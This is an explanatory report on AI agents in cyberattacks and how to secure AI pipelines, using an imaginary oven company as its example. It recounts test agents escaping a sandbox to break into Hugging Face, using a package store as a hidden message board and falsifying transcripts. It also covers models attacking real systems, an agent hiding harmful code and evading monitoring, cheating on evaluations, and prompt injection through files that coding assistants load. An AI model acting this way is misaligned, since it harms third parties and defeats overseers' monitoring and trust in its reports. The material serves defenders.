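GPT-6 Astra was barely better than GPT-5.6 Sol at avoiding detection, succeeding in 52 percent of attempts at Irregular's evasion tasks compared with 51 percent. The test suite is small, so this is limited evidence, but it is consistent with Google's observation that attackers' current frameworks sacrifice stealth for speed.

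Anthropic reports that its newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests for which it published a comparison.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must turn a software flaw into a working attack. Some of the agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. OpenAI had not intended the attack, and no threat actor was behind it.

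The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from each other. They could fetch software packages from an internal store, and they found that they could also use it as a shared message board. They then exploited a previously unknown flaw in the store to reach the internet. METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so most did neither.

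On July 16, before anyone had connected the attack to OpenAI, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion that an autonomous agent system had driven "end to end". The company reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no tampering with its public models. A later timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 recovered actions. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets whose names and files suggested test challenges and solutions.

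The agents had access to much more than a small number of datasets. OpenAI reports that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and collected credentials for its private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging. They went from running code on one server to having administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

Hugging Face, which could see the agents' actions but not their reasoning, inferred that they were trying to steal the test solutions. METR's investigators, who read the reasoning, concluded instead that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked. Many had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them.

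METR had better evidence on this point, although its investigators relied heavily on error-prone AI agents to analyse the transcripts, and OpenAI could redact the report. The disagreement is also a reason to be cautious about judging motives in other cases, since Hugging Face seems to have misjudged the main purpose of the attack despite having thousands of recorded actions.

The transcripts were not entirely reliable, because agents had developed a way to make it look as if they had run a different command from the one they actually ran. METR found small-scale falsification of this kind in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. Investigators who find an agent's session logs on an attacker's server may therefore need to compare them with the victim's records.

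### What the break-in shows about capability

OpenAI's agents chose a real company that had not agreed to a test, broke in and took data, all without human direction. The published attacks by criminals and spies include no clear case of agents doing this, so the break-in is the strongest evidence so far that agents can run an intrusion from start to finish.

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the attack was new in its speed and autonomy, not in its techniques. This is largely true of what happened inside Hugging Face, where the agents used stolen credentials to get into one system after another. But they also found several previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's package store, so they did more than repeat familiar methods.

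Few attackers could easily reproduce the attack. An unreleased model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to cooperate with other agents carried out most of it, and the test ran without the models' usual safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part but achieved less. One of its agents ran code on a Hugging Face server, but the system denied its attempts to reach more of the network.

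The agents also weren't trying to extort anyone or cause damage. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was somewhat cautious. The same model could behave very differently under a criminal's instructions.

### Other tests that reached real systems

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. No threat actor was involved. According to Anthropic's September assessment, the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they discounted signs that their targets were real. Anthropic later raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", partly because of recent incidents in cybersecurity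 tests.

AISI had a separate incident during a test that compared two practice networks, with seven models and 122 runs. An agent proposed harmful code to an outside software project, but a reviewer recognised the danger and rejected the code. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the agent then edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under another identity. Its use of an anonymity network set off AISI's monitoring, and the institute stopped the tests within about an hour of detecting unusual data transfers. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

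These incidents make ordinary test scores harder to interpret. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. An agent that cheats may lack the skill the test is meant to measure, though some cheating takes considerable skill.

### Where tests predict real attacks

Tests have been a good guide to what agents can do inside a poorly protected network. The JADEPUFFER agent and the agents in the Unit 42 case found credentials, used them to reach other systems and recovered from errors, much as agents do in "The Last Ones". ARTEMIS made false reports, much as Claude made up credentials during the 2025 espionage campaign.

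These tests are a worse guide to whether an agent can break into a network, because AISI's networks give the agent access at the start. Real attackers often fail at that stage, as the Hermes agent did on May 7 and UAT-10147 did with nearly all its targets. A model that finishes "The Last Ones" eight times in ten could still fail to get into most companies it targets.

An attacker doesn't need a high success rate. If an agent can cheaply attack a thousand companies, a 1 percent success rate produces ten victims. The test results are a poor guide to that rate because they come from repeated attempts on one practice network, not attempts on many different companies.

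The lack of defenders matters most once the agent is inside the network. In a practice network, an agent can try every password it finds without being caught. On a monitored network, one of those attempts may alert someone who cuts off its access. Even simple controls can stop part of an attack, as the code repository's rules did in the Unit 42 case. But defenders may not act in time. Hugging Face detected OpenAI's agents only after they had gained administrator access.

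Tests tend to use the strongest models, often with safeguards removed, while many attackers use cheaper open ones. AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A test of a new closed model may therefore give defenders several months' warning of what attackers will be able to run privately. But AISI cautions that this result does not predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps in performance by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

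## Attacks on training data, vector databases and model files

An intruder at a company with its own AI applications can attack more than passwords and customer records. The intruder can destroy or encrypt the company's training data and model files, steal them, or change them without anyone noticing. The intruder can also use stolen keys to access the models the company pays for, and use the company's AI systems to help with further attacks. The table applies these possibilities to the imaginary oven company and gives, for each, the best published evidence from an intrusion that agents ran.

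| Attack | At the oven company | Evidence from agent-run intrusions |
|---|---|---|
| Destruction or encryption | The intruder encrypts the model and its training conversations | JADEPUFFER's agent attempted it on a monitored server, with no confirmed victim |
| Theft | The intruder copies the model or the conversations | OpenAI's test agents opened five datasets at Hugging Face, but no threat actor was behind them |
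| Tampering | The intruder alters a repair manual in the vector database | None in the JADEPUFFER, Unit 42 or Hugging Face accounts |
| Theft of access to a model | The intruder copies the key to the commercial model | Agents obtained such keys in the Unit 42 case |
| Use of the victim's AI systems | The intruder has the company's model plan the next break-in | The Unit 42 attacker used a real company's AI services |

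### JADEPUFFER's second campaign

In July 2026, soon after Clark published the first report on JADEPUFFER, the attacker returned to the same Langflow server and entered through the same flaw. Clark links the two attacks mainly by the email address in the ransom notes. An impostor could have copied that address from the first report, but victims' replies would then have gone to somebody else's mailbox. Both attacks also came from the same internet address.

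The agent searched the server for keys and passwords and tried them on internal databases. It then tried to download ransomware that Sysdig calls ENCFORGE, but the file didn't arrive. According to Clark, the agent took 5 minutes and 24 seconds to build another way to get ENCFORGE onto the underlying machine, writing six programs, each correcting a failure in the one before. Clark's timestamps, however, show seven versions over 5 minutes and 27 seconds. Four of the six intervals between versions were shorter than 45 seconds. The pace again suggests an agent, but it isn't enough to tell whether someone was approving the steps.

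The agent may have made the job harder than necessary. When Sysdig's researchers retrieved ENCFORGE from the attacker's server, its name differed by one character from the name the agent had requested. If the names already differed during the attack, the agent could have corrected its request.

The agent's final program copied ENCFORGE from Langflow's part of the machine, where the download had failed. Clark doesn't explain how the file had since got there.

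### What ENCFORGE encrypts

In the first attack, the agent encrypted database records with a function built into the database. ENCFORGE is a finished program that searches a whole machine for about 180 file types, including model checkpoints, weights in most common formats, a widely used vector index type and several training dataset formats. The operator can add other types, and the program's help text suggests adding fine-tuning adapters and an older format for model weights. The Hacker News argues that general-purpose ransomware would have little reason to mention either.

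Clark goes further and says that ENCFORGE was designed for AI systems rather than adapted to them. This is harder to accept, because the program also contains code for closing Outlook and Word. The 22 formats Clark names for models, embeddings and datasets are about an eighth of the total, and some, such as Parquet, often hold ordinary business data. ENCFORGE looks more like general ransomware whose author took care to include AI files.

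ENCFORGE encrypts only parts of each file, which saves time when a single model takes up many gigabytes. Its keys also let the operator restore the files after a payment, which was probably impossible in the first attack. The program can't send files anywhere, and Clark found no evidence that the agent copied any by other means. A victim with good backups would therefore have little reason to pay.

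It is unclear whether an agent wrote ENCFORGE. Clark treats its help text as typical of agentic attackers, but programs of this kind usually include help text. Clark also writes that JADEPUFFER improved its tools in "a matter of days". But the first attack was in June, so the operator had more time than that, and could also have bought the program or written it earlier. The evidence for an agent comes from how ENCFORGE was delivered.

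### Whether ENCFORGE has encrypted anyone's models

Sysdig has published no evidence that ENCFORGE encrypted a real company's models. Sysdig's researchers described a single session and named no victim, according to The Hacker News. The agent's final program started the encryption and then counted the encrypted files, but Sysdig didn't publish the count. The session therefore shows that the agent tried to encrypt files, but the gap in Clark's account leaves some doubt about whether ENCFORGE ran at all.

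The server was very probably a decoy, for the same reasons as in the first attack. Sysdig does use decoys of this kind, and VPN Central's *Critical Langflow flaw was exploited within 20 hours* describes other attackers that Sysdig observed on them. Any models on the server may therefore have been worthless.

News coverage has made the attack sound more damaging than Clark's account does. *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that ENCFORGE "swept every model variant on shared storage in one pass", but Clark said only that, in general, a single run would encrypt every model on a company's shared storage.

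There could be victims that Sysdig doesn't know about. The agent labeled its encryption run, which Clark interprets as a sign that the operator was tracking several targets. But an operator with only one target might also label a run. The Hacker News asked Sysdig how large the campaign was but had received no answer when it published its article.

### The cost of rebuilding a model

Clark estimates that rebuilding one encrypted model would cost a company $75,000 to $500,000. The estimate is for a typical fine-tuned model in commercial use, and covers rented computing for several training runs and the engineers' time to plan, manage and check them. Clark says that the computing for one run is fairly cheap, and that the cost comes from repeated experiments and labour. The cost rises mainly with the size of the model and the complexity of the company's data. Clark doesn't give a breakdown or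 name a company that has paid such costs.

The estimate is for one model, and many companies keep several on the same storage. If the oven company had separate models for customers, repairers and sales staff, tripling the estimate would give $225,000 to $1.5 million. The true cost would probably be lower, because the models would share much of their data and the engineers could apply what they learned from the first to the others.

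The cost depends most on what survives the attack.

| What survives | What the company has to do | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the current model | Copy it back and test it | A small fraction of Clark's estimate |
| An older copy and the training data | Repeat the work done since that copy | Part of the estimate |
| The training data and a record of the successful run | Repeat that run and test the result | Probably below the estimate |
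| The training data only | Repeat the experiments as well | About $75,000 to $500,000 |
| None of these | Reconstruct the data, then train | The estimate plus an unknown amount |

A company that has lost its model but kept its training settings can repeat the run that worked without redoing the failed experiments. The new model will differ slightly from the old one because training involves some randomness.

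Losing the training data is much worse. Clark writes that the company would have to go back to the original base model and reconstruct its dataset before it could retrain, but doesn't estimate the cost. Some of the oven company's customer conversations might survive in staff email accounts, but employees would have to find, select and clean them again. If no copy survived, the company would need years of new conversations. The vector database would be easier to replace if the repair manuals survived.

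A clean backup can undo most of the damage. A finished model doesn't change while it answers questions, so a copy from the end of training is still complete months later. This makes a model easier to back up than ordinary business data such as a customer database, which changes every day, though model files can be very large.

Clark has a harder case in mind, in which engineers keep improving the model and the last clean copy is weeks or months old. The company then loses the work done since that copy. If the oven company spent $100,000 on its model at a steady rate over 20 weeks, and its last clean copy was two weeks old, it would have to repeat about $10,000 of work. Mascellino treats Clark's full estimate as the cost of repeating the lost work, but Clark also presents it as the cost of rebuilding the whole model, which makes more sense.

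Clark's statement that encrypted model files "cannot be restored after they are wiped" is therefore wrong as a general claim. The same report discusses restoring them from backups, recommends keeping offline copies, and concludes only that companies "often cannot" restore their models. Files encrypted by ENCFORGE are also not wiped, since the operator may have the key. The warning does apply to companies that back up their databases but not their models, or that keep the backup where the ransomware can reach it.

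### Theft of models and datasets

Google has reported thefts of proprietary models, prompts, source code and research from organisations in healthcare, government, media and technology, according to SecurityBrief US. Techzine's *Google: hackers built an attack campaign in six hours using AI* also covers these thefts and doesn't attribute them to agents. The thefts show that attackers want models, but they don't show that agents have stolen any.

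Larger model files can be harder to steal unnoticed. An adapter may be small enough to copy in seconds, but the full weights of a large model can take up hundreds of gigabytes, and a company that monitors its outgoing traffic might notice the transfer.

Someone can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking into its owner's systems, by sending the model a great many questions and training another model on the answers. This is called distillation, and it isn't an intrusion even if an agent sends the questions. Techzine reports that some campaigns against Google's models used more than 100 million prompts. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports that the attempts Google blocked in 2025 came from private companies and researchers, not state-backed groups. Google considers distillation of its models intellectual property theft.

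### Tampering with training data

An attacker can try to change a model's behaviour by adding or altering examples in its training data, but this has no effect until the company next trains the model. Tampering with a vector database takes effect sooner, because an altered passage can appear in the answer to the next question. If someone changed a gas pressure in one of the oven company's repair manuals, the assistant might repeat the dangerous figure while appearing to work normally.

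Neither Clark nor Unit 42 reports that an agent altered training data, embeddings or weights, and Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models. In the closest attempt, the attacker described by Unit 42 tried to hide backdoors in the company's infrastructure files but was blocked. Those backdoors could have given the attacker another way in, but they would not have changed how a model behaved.

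These cases are weak evidence of how often tampering happens. Ransomware victims get a note, and stolen data may turn up for sale, but a company may never notice a few altered examples among thousands. Investigators usually have to compare the data with a trusted copy to find them. But most criminals have little to gain from altering a company's training data, since encryption and theft are more obvious ways to make money, though spies and saboteurs may have better reasons to try.

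### UNC6780 and compromised AI software

Other attackers tamper with the software that AI developers download. Techzine reports that the group UNC6780, also known as TeamPCP, has been compromising packages on PyPI, npm and Docker Hub since March 2026. Developers share software through these services, so one compromised package can reach many companies.

The group's malware, DUSTMAKER, steals tokens from the automated systems that build software. The group can use these tokens to publish malicious packages that carry a valid record of where and how they were built, so a developer who checks the record will find nothing wrong.

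AI gateways are especially valuable targets because they connect a company's applications to models from several providers and usually hold the keys to all of them. Digital Watch's *Google warns adversaries are industrialising AI-enabled cyberattacks* reports that attackers have compromised gateway tools such as LiteLLM. Google warned that attackers could then steal keys, deploy ransomware or use a company's internal AI systems for reconnaissance and data theft. Digital Watch doesn't name the attackers, though the method resembles UNC6780's.

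UNC6780 relies on ordinary malware, but that malware can use the victims' own AI agents to carry out part of the attack. It leaves files in folders that AI coding assistants load automatically, and instructions in these files make the assistant run the attackers' scripts without the developer noticing. The malware also contains text designed to make AI-based security scanners refuse to analyse the code. Nothing in Techzine's account suggests that an agent planned or ran the campaign.

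### Stolen keys and LLMjacking

Criminals who steal access to a model can use it themselves or sell it. Techzine describes a large LLMjacking campaign in which the thieves resold access for 40 to 60 percent below the retail price, while the victims were billed for the usage. Average market prices for AI accounts doubled in 2026, possibly because demand grew or because providers made accounts harder to steal.

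LLMjacking doesn't require an agent. VPN Central's *Hackers Exploit Langflow Flaw to Steal AWS Keys and Build NATS-Based Botnet* describes an attacker who took Amazon cloud credentials from a Langflow target, checked that they worked and used them to query several services. One was Bedrock, Amazon's service for using AI models, which VPN Central takes as a sign that the attacker wanted to use models without paying. A simple script could have done all of this.

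Agents can also steal the keys, and one successful theft can help pay for the next attack. JADEPUFFER's agent looked for them in both attacks, and the agents in the Unit 42 case obtained keys to a company's cloud AI systems.

People who use hijacked models also take a risk. SANS ISC's *The Coding-Agent Trap* describes a decoy that imitated a model service. Somebody found it and added it to a network that offered "free" access to models. A real user's coding agent then connected to the decoy and sent it the session history, the contents of the user's working folders and a list of the agent's tools. The decoy sent the agent no instructions, but a malicious operator could have read the user's work or manipulated the agent.

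### Victims' AI systems as attack tools

The Unit 42 case is the clearest reported example of attackers using a victim's AI systems for the rest of an intrusion. The victim paid for the computing, and the attackers' requests to its models were harder to distinguish from those of its employees. Unit 42 doesn't report how much the victim paid or which later steps depended on these models.

According to Techzine, the China-linked group UNC6508 runs open models on compromised machines to avoid monitoring by commercial AI companies. Techzine doesn't report whether these models direct agents.

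In October 2026 Sekoia, a security company, described an attack on a decoy server running Flowise, which, like Langflow, connects models to data and other software. The attacker stole credentials from the server and tried to use its AI agent to help plan attacks. The attacker apparently questioned the agent interactively, which suggests that a person was typing the questions.

Symantec, another security company, found an agent designed from the start to run on other people's models. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) describes how it searches the internet for exposed model services and sends them its requests. The agent had about 74 tools for finding targets, exploiting flaws, stealing databases and credentials, and controlling infected machines. Its instructions allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval. They also disguised the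 theft of credentials as ordinary development work to get around the safety controls of commercial models.

Symantec captured these instructions in the summer of 2026 with a decoy that imitated an unprotected AI service. The agent sent them because it treated the decoy as a usable model. The decoy didn't run any of the agent's tools, so the instructions are evidence only of the agent's design. The 100,000 actions are a limit, not the number the agent took, and Poireault reports no confirmed victims.

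An attacker who uses models run by strangers saves money and doesn't risk losing an account, but whoever runs the model can read the agent's instructions and any stolen passwords it sends. The attacker also has no guarantee that the model's answers are trustworthy.

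## Securing machine-learning pipelines and exposed AI tools

In both JADEPUFFER attacks, the agent got in through Langflow, a tool that connects the parts of an AI application. Companies often start using such tools before securing them. A data scientist can install Langflow in an afternoon, connect it to the company's files and put it online for colleagues to try. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) notes that data science teams run many Langflow servers and may not update them as promptly as a company's main systems.

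Many AI tools don't require a login when first installed, including Langflow, Marimo, Flowise and the vector databases ChromaDB and Milvus, according to Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*. People who run Langflow may also have a good reason to put it on the internet, because it offers a public page where outsiders can try a project (Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity, 2026, *Same Target, Different Playbooks*). An attacker who gets into such a server often finds keys to many other systems.

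### Langflow's flaws

In May 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added a Langflow flaw to its public catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. JADEPUFFER's agent still used that flaw to break into a server in June and July 2026. The server was very probably a decoy that Sysdig had left vulnerable on purpose, so this doesn't prove that a company had neglected its updates. Reiter and colleagues at the security company VulnCheck have better evidence of neglect, because they could see hundreds of vulnerable Langflow servers on the internet in August 2026.

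On March 17, 2026, Langflow's developers disclosed another serious flaw, in a function that anyone could use without logging in because it lets visitors run projects the owner has made public. Sysdig set up decoys within hours and recorded the first attack about 20 hours after the disclosure. Nobody had published an exploit, so the attackers apparently built theirs from the developers' description. Five hours after the first attack, one attacker was copying keys and passwords from a decoy.

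Attackers may have attacked other servers sooner, since Sysdig's decoys weren't running when the description appeared. Sysdig counted attacks from only six internet addresses in the first 48 hours, and thinks four of them probably belonged to one operator. It doesn't attribute the attacks to AI agents.

Before 2026, VulnCheck knew of only one Langflow flaw that attackers had exploited. By mid-August its list had 12, and CISA's catalogue included six of them.

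| Type of flaw | VulnCheck listed it | CISA listed it | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing login check | April 12, 2025 | May 5, 2025 | 23 |
| Failure to check where a request comes from | January 23, 2026 | May 21, 2026 | 118 |
| Use of code from an untrusted source | February 14, 2026 | July 21, 2026 | 157 |
| Code injection (the March flaw) | March 19, 2026 | March 25, 2026 | 6 |
| Weak check of a user's permissions | June 26, 2026 | July 7, 2026 | 11 |
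| Code injection | August 4, 2026 | August 4, 2026 | 0 |

VulnCheck sells this kind of information, so it benefits from being early, but Sysdig confirmed with decoys that attackers were using the March flaw a week before CISA listed it. CISA's catalogue is a good list of flaws that a company must fix, but a poor guide to when to start fixing them.

### How many AI tools are exposed

Censys counted 267,915 internet addresses with exposed AI software in July 2026, up 63 percent from 164,088 nine months earlier. The count covers 44 products, according to *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026). n8n, the automation tool that the Hermes agent chose to attack in May, has by far the most exposed servers, at 113,926. In a preview with somewhat higher totals, Censys (2026) reported that exposed Langflow servers had increased by 169 percent over the same nine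 months.

Exposure can also fall. Pogorelec reports that Censys found two exposed control panels for the agent platform OpenClaw six days after the panels were first released in January 2026, and 85,478 by April 7. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical* (Hinton, 2026) reports that n8n had more than twice as many exposed servers as OpenClaw in July, so OpenClaw must have had fewer than 57,000. Unless Censys changed its method, the number of exposed OpenClaw panels fell by at least a third in three months.

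Censys points out that attackers can't necessarily enter an exposed server. Hinton reports that Censys could read the software version on 89 percent of the n8n servers, and that 76 percent of those ran a release with at least one critical flaw. That would be about 77,000 servers. But many flaws can be exploited only under certain conditions. The Hermes agent, for example, found three n8n servers running a vulnerable version but couldn't exploit any of them.

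Missing logins are a more direct danger, and some products have far more of them than others. Marr, in *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, found that 1,652 of more than 5,200 exposed servers running Ollama, a program for running open models, required no login. Only 25 of more than 300 Langflow servers and 24 of more than 12,000 servers running Open WebUI, a chat interface, had none. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* explains that Ollama can be reached only from its own machine until the owner changes one setting.

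Counts of the same product can differ widely. Marr found about 2,650 exposed Flowise servers, while AlgeriaTech's *When AI Speed Defeats AI Security* cites an early-2026 review that counted 12,000 to 15,000 vulnerable ones. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) found 12,520 services using the Model Context Protocol and more than 21,000 eight days later. The protocol makes login optional. Censys had only just begun looking for these services, so much of the increase probably came from better scanning.

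Attackers are searching for these systems too. GreyNoise, which monitors internet scanning, recorded 91,403 attack sessions on decoys that imitated Ollama between October 2025 and January 2026. *First Publicly Confirmed Threat Actor Targeting AI Systems* quotes a GreyNoise researcher who found that two addresses produced 80,469 of those sessions in 11 days of scanning for servers that would give free access to commercial models.

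### Defending the oven company's Langflow server

The imaginary oven company's customers need to reach its website, but not Langflow. The company can let only the website's server connect to Langflow and keep the administration pages on its internal network. Attackers who scan the internet for Langflow then wouldn't find the company's copy, and the flaws in the table would be much harder to use. An attacker who had already broken into another of the company's computers could still reach Langflow.

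Langflow's own login gives less protection because several of the flaws let an attacker skip it. Sysdig recommends putting a separate program in front of Langflow that checks each visitor's identity before passing anything on. This would have kept strangers' requests from reaching the function that contained the March flaw.

Even with these measures, attackers can send messages to the model, because customers need to. Wiz recorded attempts on its decoys to make AI agents run commands by sending them instructions as text, a method known as prompt injection. In some cases, the attackers installed cryptocurrency-mining software. Wiz inferred the method from activity on the machines and did not capture the messages. The attack needs an agent with access to a command line, which the oven company's assistant doesn't have. But if the assistant can look up any order, a customer might persuade it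 to reveal somebody else's address. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in December 2025 that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely, so it is safer to limit what the assistant can do.

Updates remove known flaws, but one update is seldom enough. In July 2026, Clark advised companies to install Langflow 1.3.0 or later, which fixes the flaw that JADEPUFFER's agent used. A company that installed 1.3.0 would still have been open to the March flaw, which affects versions before 1.9.0, according to Paganini's *U.S. CISA adds a Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog* (2026). The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Active exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in IBM Langflow OSS* warns that versions up to 1.10.0 contain the flaw that CISA listed in August. It advises installing the latest version, which is better advice than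 naming a specific one.

Few companies update quickly enough to beat the fastest attackers. Sysdig puts the median time to install a security update at about 20 days, while the first attack in March came after 20 hours. Pogorelec reports that, according to Censys, owners of exposed Jenkins servers, which build and test software, upgraded 5 to 9 percent of them a month, and the disclosure of new flaws made little difference. Owners of Cleo's file-transfer software did react after a ransomware gang claimed attacks on it. Geller (2026), in *Internet exposure of AI tools, ICS devices continues to grow*, argues, however, that disclosures and hacking campaigns have hardly reduced the amount of important infrastructure left online.

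The oven company has an easier option, which is to switch the assistant off and ask customers to telephone until an update is ready. It should also check the server for intruders, since an update doesn't remove anyone already inside. Reiter and colleagues describe an attacker who entered one of their decoys through the 2025 flaw in April 2026. The attacker was still there in late June, and had meanwhile used a newer Langflow flaw to install another program.

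#### Keys

JADEPUFFER's agent searched Langflow's settings for keys soon after it broke in. Clark therefore recommends keeping keys in a secrets manager, a separate service that provides them on request. An intruder who copies Langflow's settings or an old backup of them would find no keys there.

The protection is weaker against an intruder who controls Langflow while it is running. Langflow needs to fetch the keys to work, so the intruder can usually fetch them the same way. On Wiz's decoys, attackers took a master key from a running program's memory because the key wasn't stored in any file. In the Marimo intrusion, the attacker used stolen cloud credentials to fetch a login key from a secrets store of this kind.

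Limits on each key therefore matter more than where the company keeps it. The assistant needs to search the vector database but not change it, and to look up one customer's oven but not list every order. In the object store, it only needs to add new conversations, so its key shouldn't allow it to read, overwrite or delete anything. With these limits, an intruder could still watch conversations as they pass through Langflow, but could not copy the training data or wipe the models.

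Microsoft (2026) recommends giving each team its own key to commercial models, with a spending limit on each key. A limit of $50 a day would keep the oven company from getting a $100,000 bill, as some victims have, though it wouldn't prevent LLMjacking.

After a break-in, the company has to replace every key that Langflow could use, but it should rebuild the server first. Microsoft investigated an attack on RAGFlow, a tool that lets models search documents, in which the intruder altered the program to copy each new model key an administrator entered. Replacing the keys on that server would have given the new ones to the attacker.

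#### Control over the machine

Many companies run Langflow in a container, a closed-off part of a computer that holds one program and the files it needs. Some also give Langflow access to the software that manages the containers. Clark explains that this access amounts to administrator rights over the whole machine and Langflow doesn't need it. In July, JADEPUFFER's agent used it to try to run its ransomware outside Langflow's container.

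Microsoft found the same weakness in an attack on Kestra, a tool that automates sequences of tasks. The intruder used Kestra's access to the container software to read the settings of other containers on the machine, which can include passwords. Microsoft doesn't attribute the RAGFlow or Kestra attacks to AI agents, but an agent could exploit the same access.

The oven company should remove this access and run Langflow under an account without administrator rights. An intruder who took over Langflow would then need another flaw to reach the rest of the computer. The intruder would still control Langflow and its keys, so this measure mainly protects whatever else the company keeps on that computer. The models and training data would be safer on a different one.

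#### Outgoing connections

The assistant needs to contact only the company's own models, databases and object store, and one commercial model provider, so a firewall can block all its other connections. In the first JADEPUFFER attack, such a rule would have stopped the agent from using Sysdig's server to attack a stranger's database. It would also have blocked the server's contact with the attacker every half hour. Microsoft and Clark both recommend this rule.

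Limiting outbound connections to a list of permitted destinations can't stop all theft. An attacker who controls Langflow can receive stolen data in its replies, which travel over the connection the attacker opened from outside. In July, JADEPUFFER's agent got some of its results through Langflow's error messages. An intruder can also misuse the permitted connections, for example by deleting files in the object store if the key allows it. The list also needs upkeep, because the assistant will stop working if the model provider changes its address and nobody updates the rule.

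### Protecting the models and data

An intruder who gets past these defences may try to encrypt the company's models, as JADEPUFFER's agent did with ENCFORGE. Giving each program its own access rights can limit the damage. At the oven company, the training program needs to read the conversations and write new models. The program that answers questions only needs to read the finished model, and Langflow needs no access to the files because it sends its questions to that program. Clark advises against letting a web application's account read model weights or training data. But access rights don't protect files from an intruder who has gained administrator rights on the machine.

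For that case, the company needs a copy that the intruder can't change. It can keep one on a disk that it disconnects after each backup, or in a storage service that prevents files from being changed or deleted before a set date. A second copy on the same server would not be enough. Neither would the computer's built-in recovery copies, because ENCFORGE contains code to delete them on Windows.

The oven company should regularly restore its backup copy of the model on a clean computer and ask it a fixed set of questions with known answers. This would reveal a damaged file or a missing part, such as the original model that an adapter modifies. It would also show how long a restoration takes.

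Older backups matter more after tampering than after encryption by ransomware. Victims notice ransomware quickly, so yesterday's backup is normally good. If someone altered the training conversations in March and the company noticed in June, every backup from the last 30 days would contain the changes. Keeping one backup from each month for a year would cost little at the scale of a fine-tuned model.

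A checksum, a short code calculated from a file, can help the company find the last good copy of the model, because almost any change to the file produces a different code. The company can record the checksum when training ends and check the model against it each time the model is loaded. An intruder who can change both the model and the recorded checksum can hide the tampering, so the company should store the checksum elsewhere or add a digital signature. Creating a valid signature requires a secret key, which the company can keep off the server.

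Neither method can show whether the file was good in the first place. If an attacker slips false repair advice into the training conversations before the company signs them, the signature will still be valid. Someone has to review at least a sample of the new training data and compare the new model's answers with the old one's.

The format of a model file also affects security. Pickle, an older format that many PyTorch models use, can contain instructions that run when a program opens the file. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported finding two models on Hugging Face with malicious code hidden in pickle files. Safetensors, another format, prevents this attack by storing a model's numerical weights without executable instructions, but the weights can still make the model behave badly.

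The most important backup for the vector database is a copy of the repair manuals. The company can rebuild the database from them if it also keeps the program that splits them into passages and a record of which model produced the embeddings. Embeddings from different models aren't comparable, so if that model is no longer available, the company has to embed every passage again with a new one. A separate copy of the database is also useful because restoring it may be faster than rebuilding, but after tampering, rebuilding from trusted manuals is safer.

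### Packages, models and data from outside

The oven company's system also contains many components made by others, including Langflow, the packages it depends on and the original language model. UNC6780's malware spread through packages like these. A company can pin a package by specifying the exact version it wants and recording its checksum. Its computers will then reject a newer version published by an attacker, or a file that someone swapped on the download server.

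Pinning conflicts with rapid updates. A company that pinned Langflow in February and forgot about it would have kept the March flaw indefinitely. One reasonable compromise is to wait a few days before accepting routine releases, in the hope that others will find any malicious code, but to install fixes for exploited flaws at once. Companies may have little time to tell the two kinds of release apart, since attackers needed only 20 hours to exploit the March flaw.

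Checking the record of a package's origin exposes a simple imitation, but not a package from an attacker who has stolen the real build system's tokens, as UNC6780 did.

With an inventory, the company knows what it has to protect. In *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues counted 2,130 newly disclosed AI-related flaws in 2025, over a third more than in 2024. The oven company can ignore nearly all of them if it knows which products and versions it runs. The inventory should also list models and datasets, with the source, checksum and owner of each and the systems that use it. If a supplier withdraws a compromised model, the company can then find every adapter it trained on that model. An inventory doesn't stop attacks by itself, and it soon becomes useless if employees install tools without telling anyone.

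### Official guidance and the evidence behind it

The most detailed official advice on protecting training data is *AI Data Security*, which CISA, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published in May 2025. It recommends checksums, digital signatures, records of where data came from, encryption and access controls. It deals mainly with the risk that somebody will supply or insert bad data, and none of the published intrusions by agents clearly involved that. Guidance on AI agents from the Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts applies more closely to the Langflow cases, because it warns about systems that gather prompts, documents and keys in one place.

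The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does more to classify the problem than to advise small companies on what to do. Its *Adversarial Machine Learning* (March 2025) sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and access, and describes the limits of known defences. In December 2025 NIST published a preliminary draft that applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI systems and to attacks that use AI.

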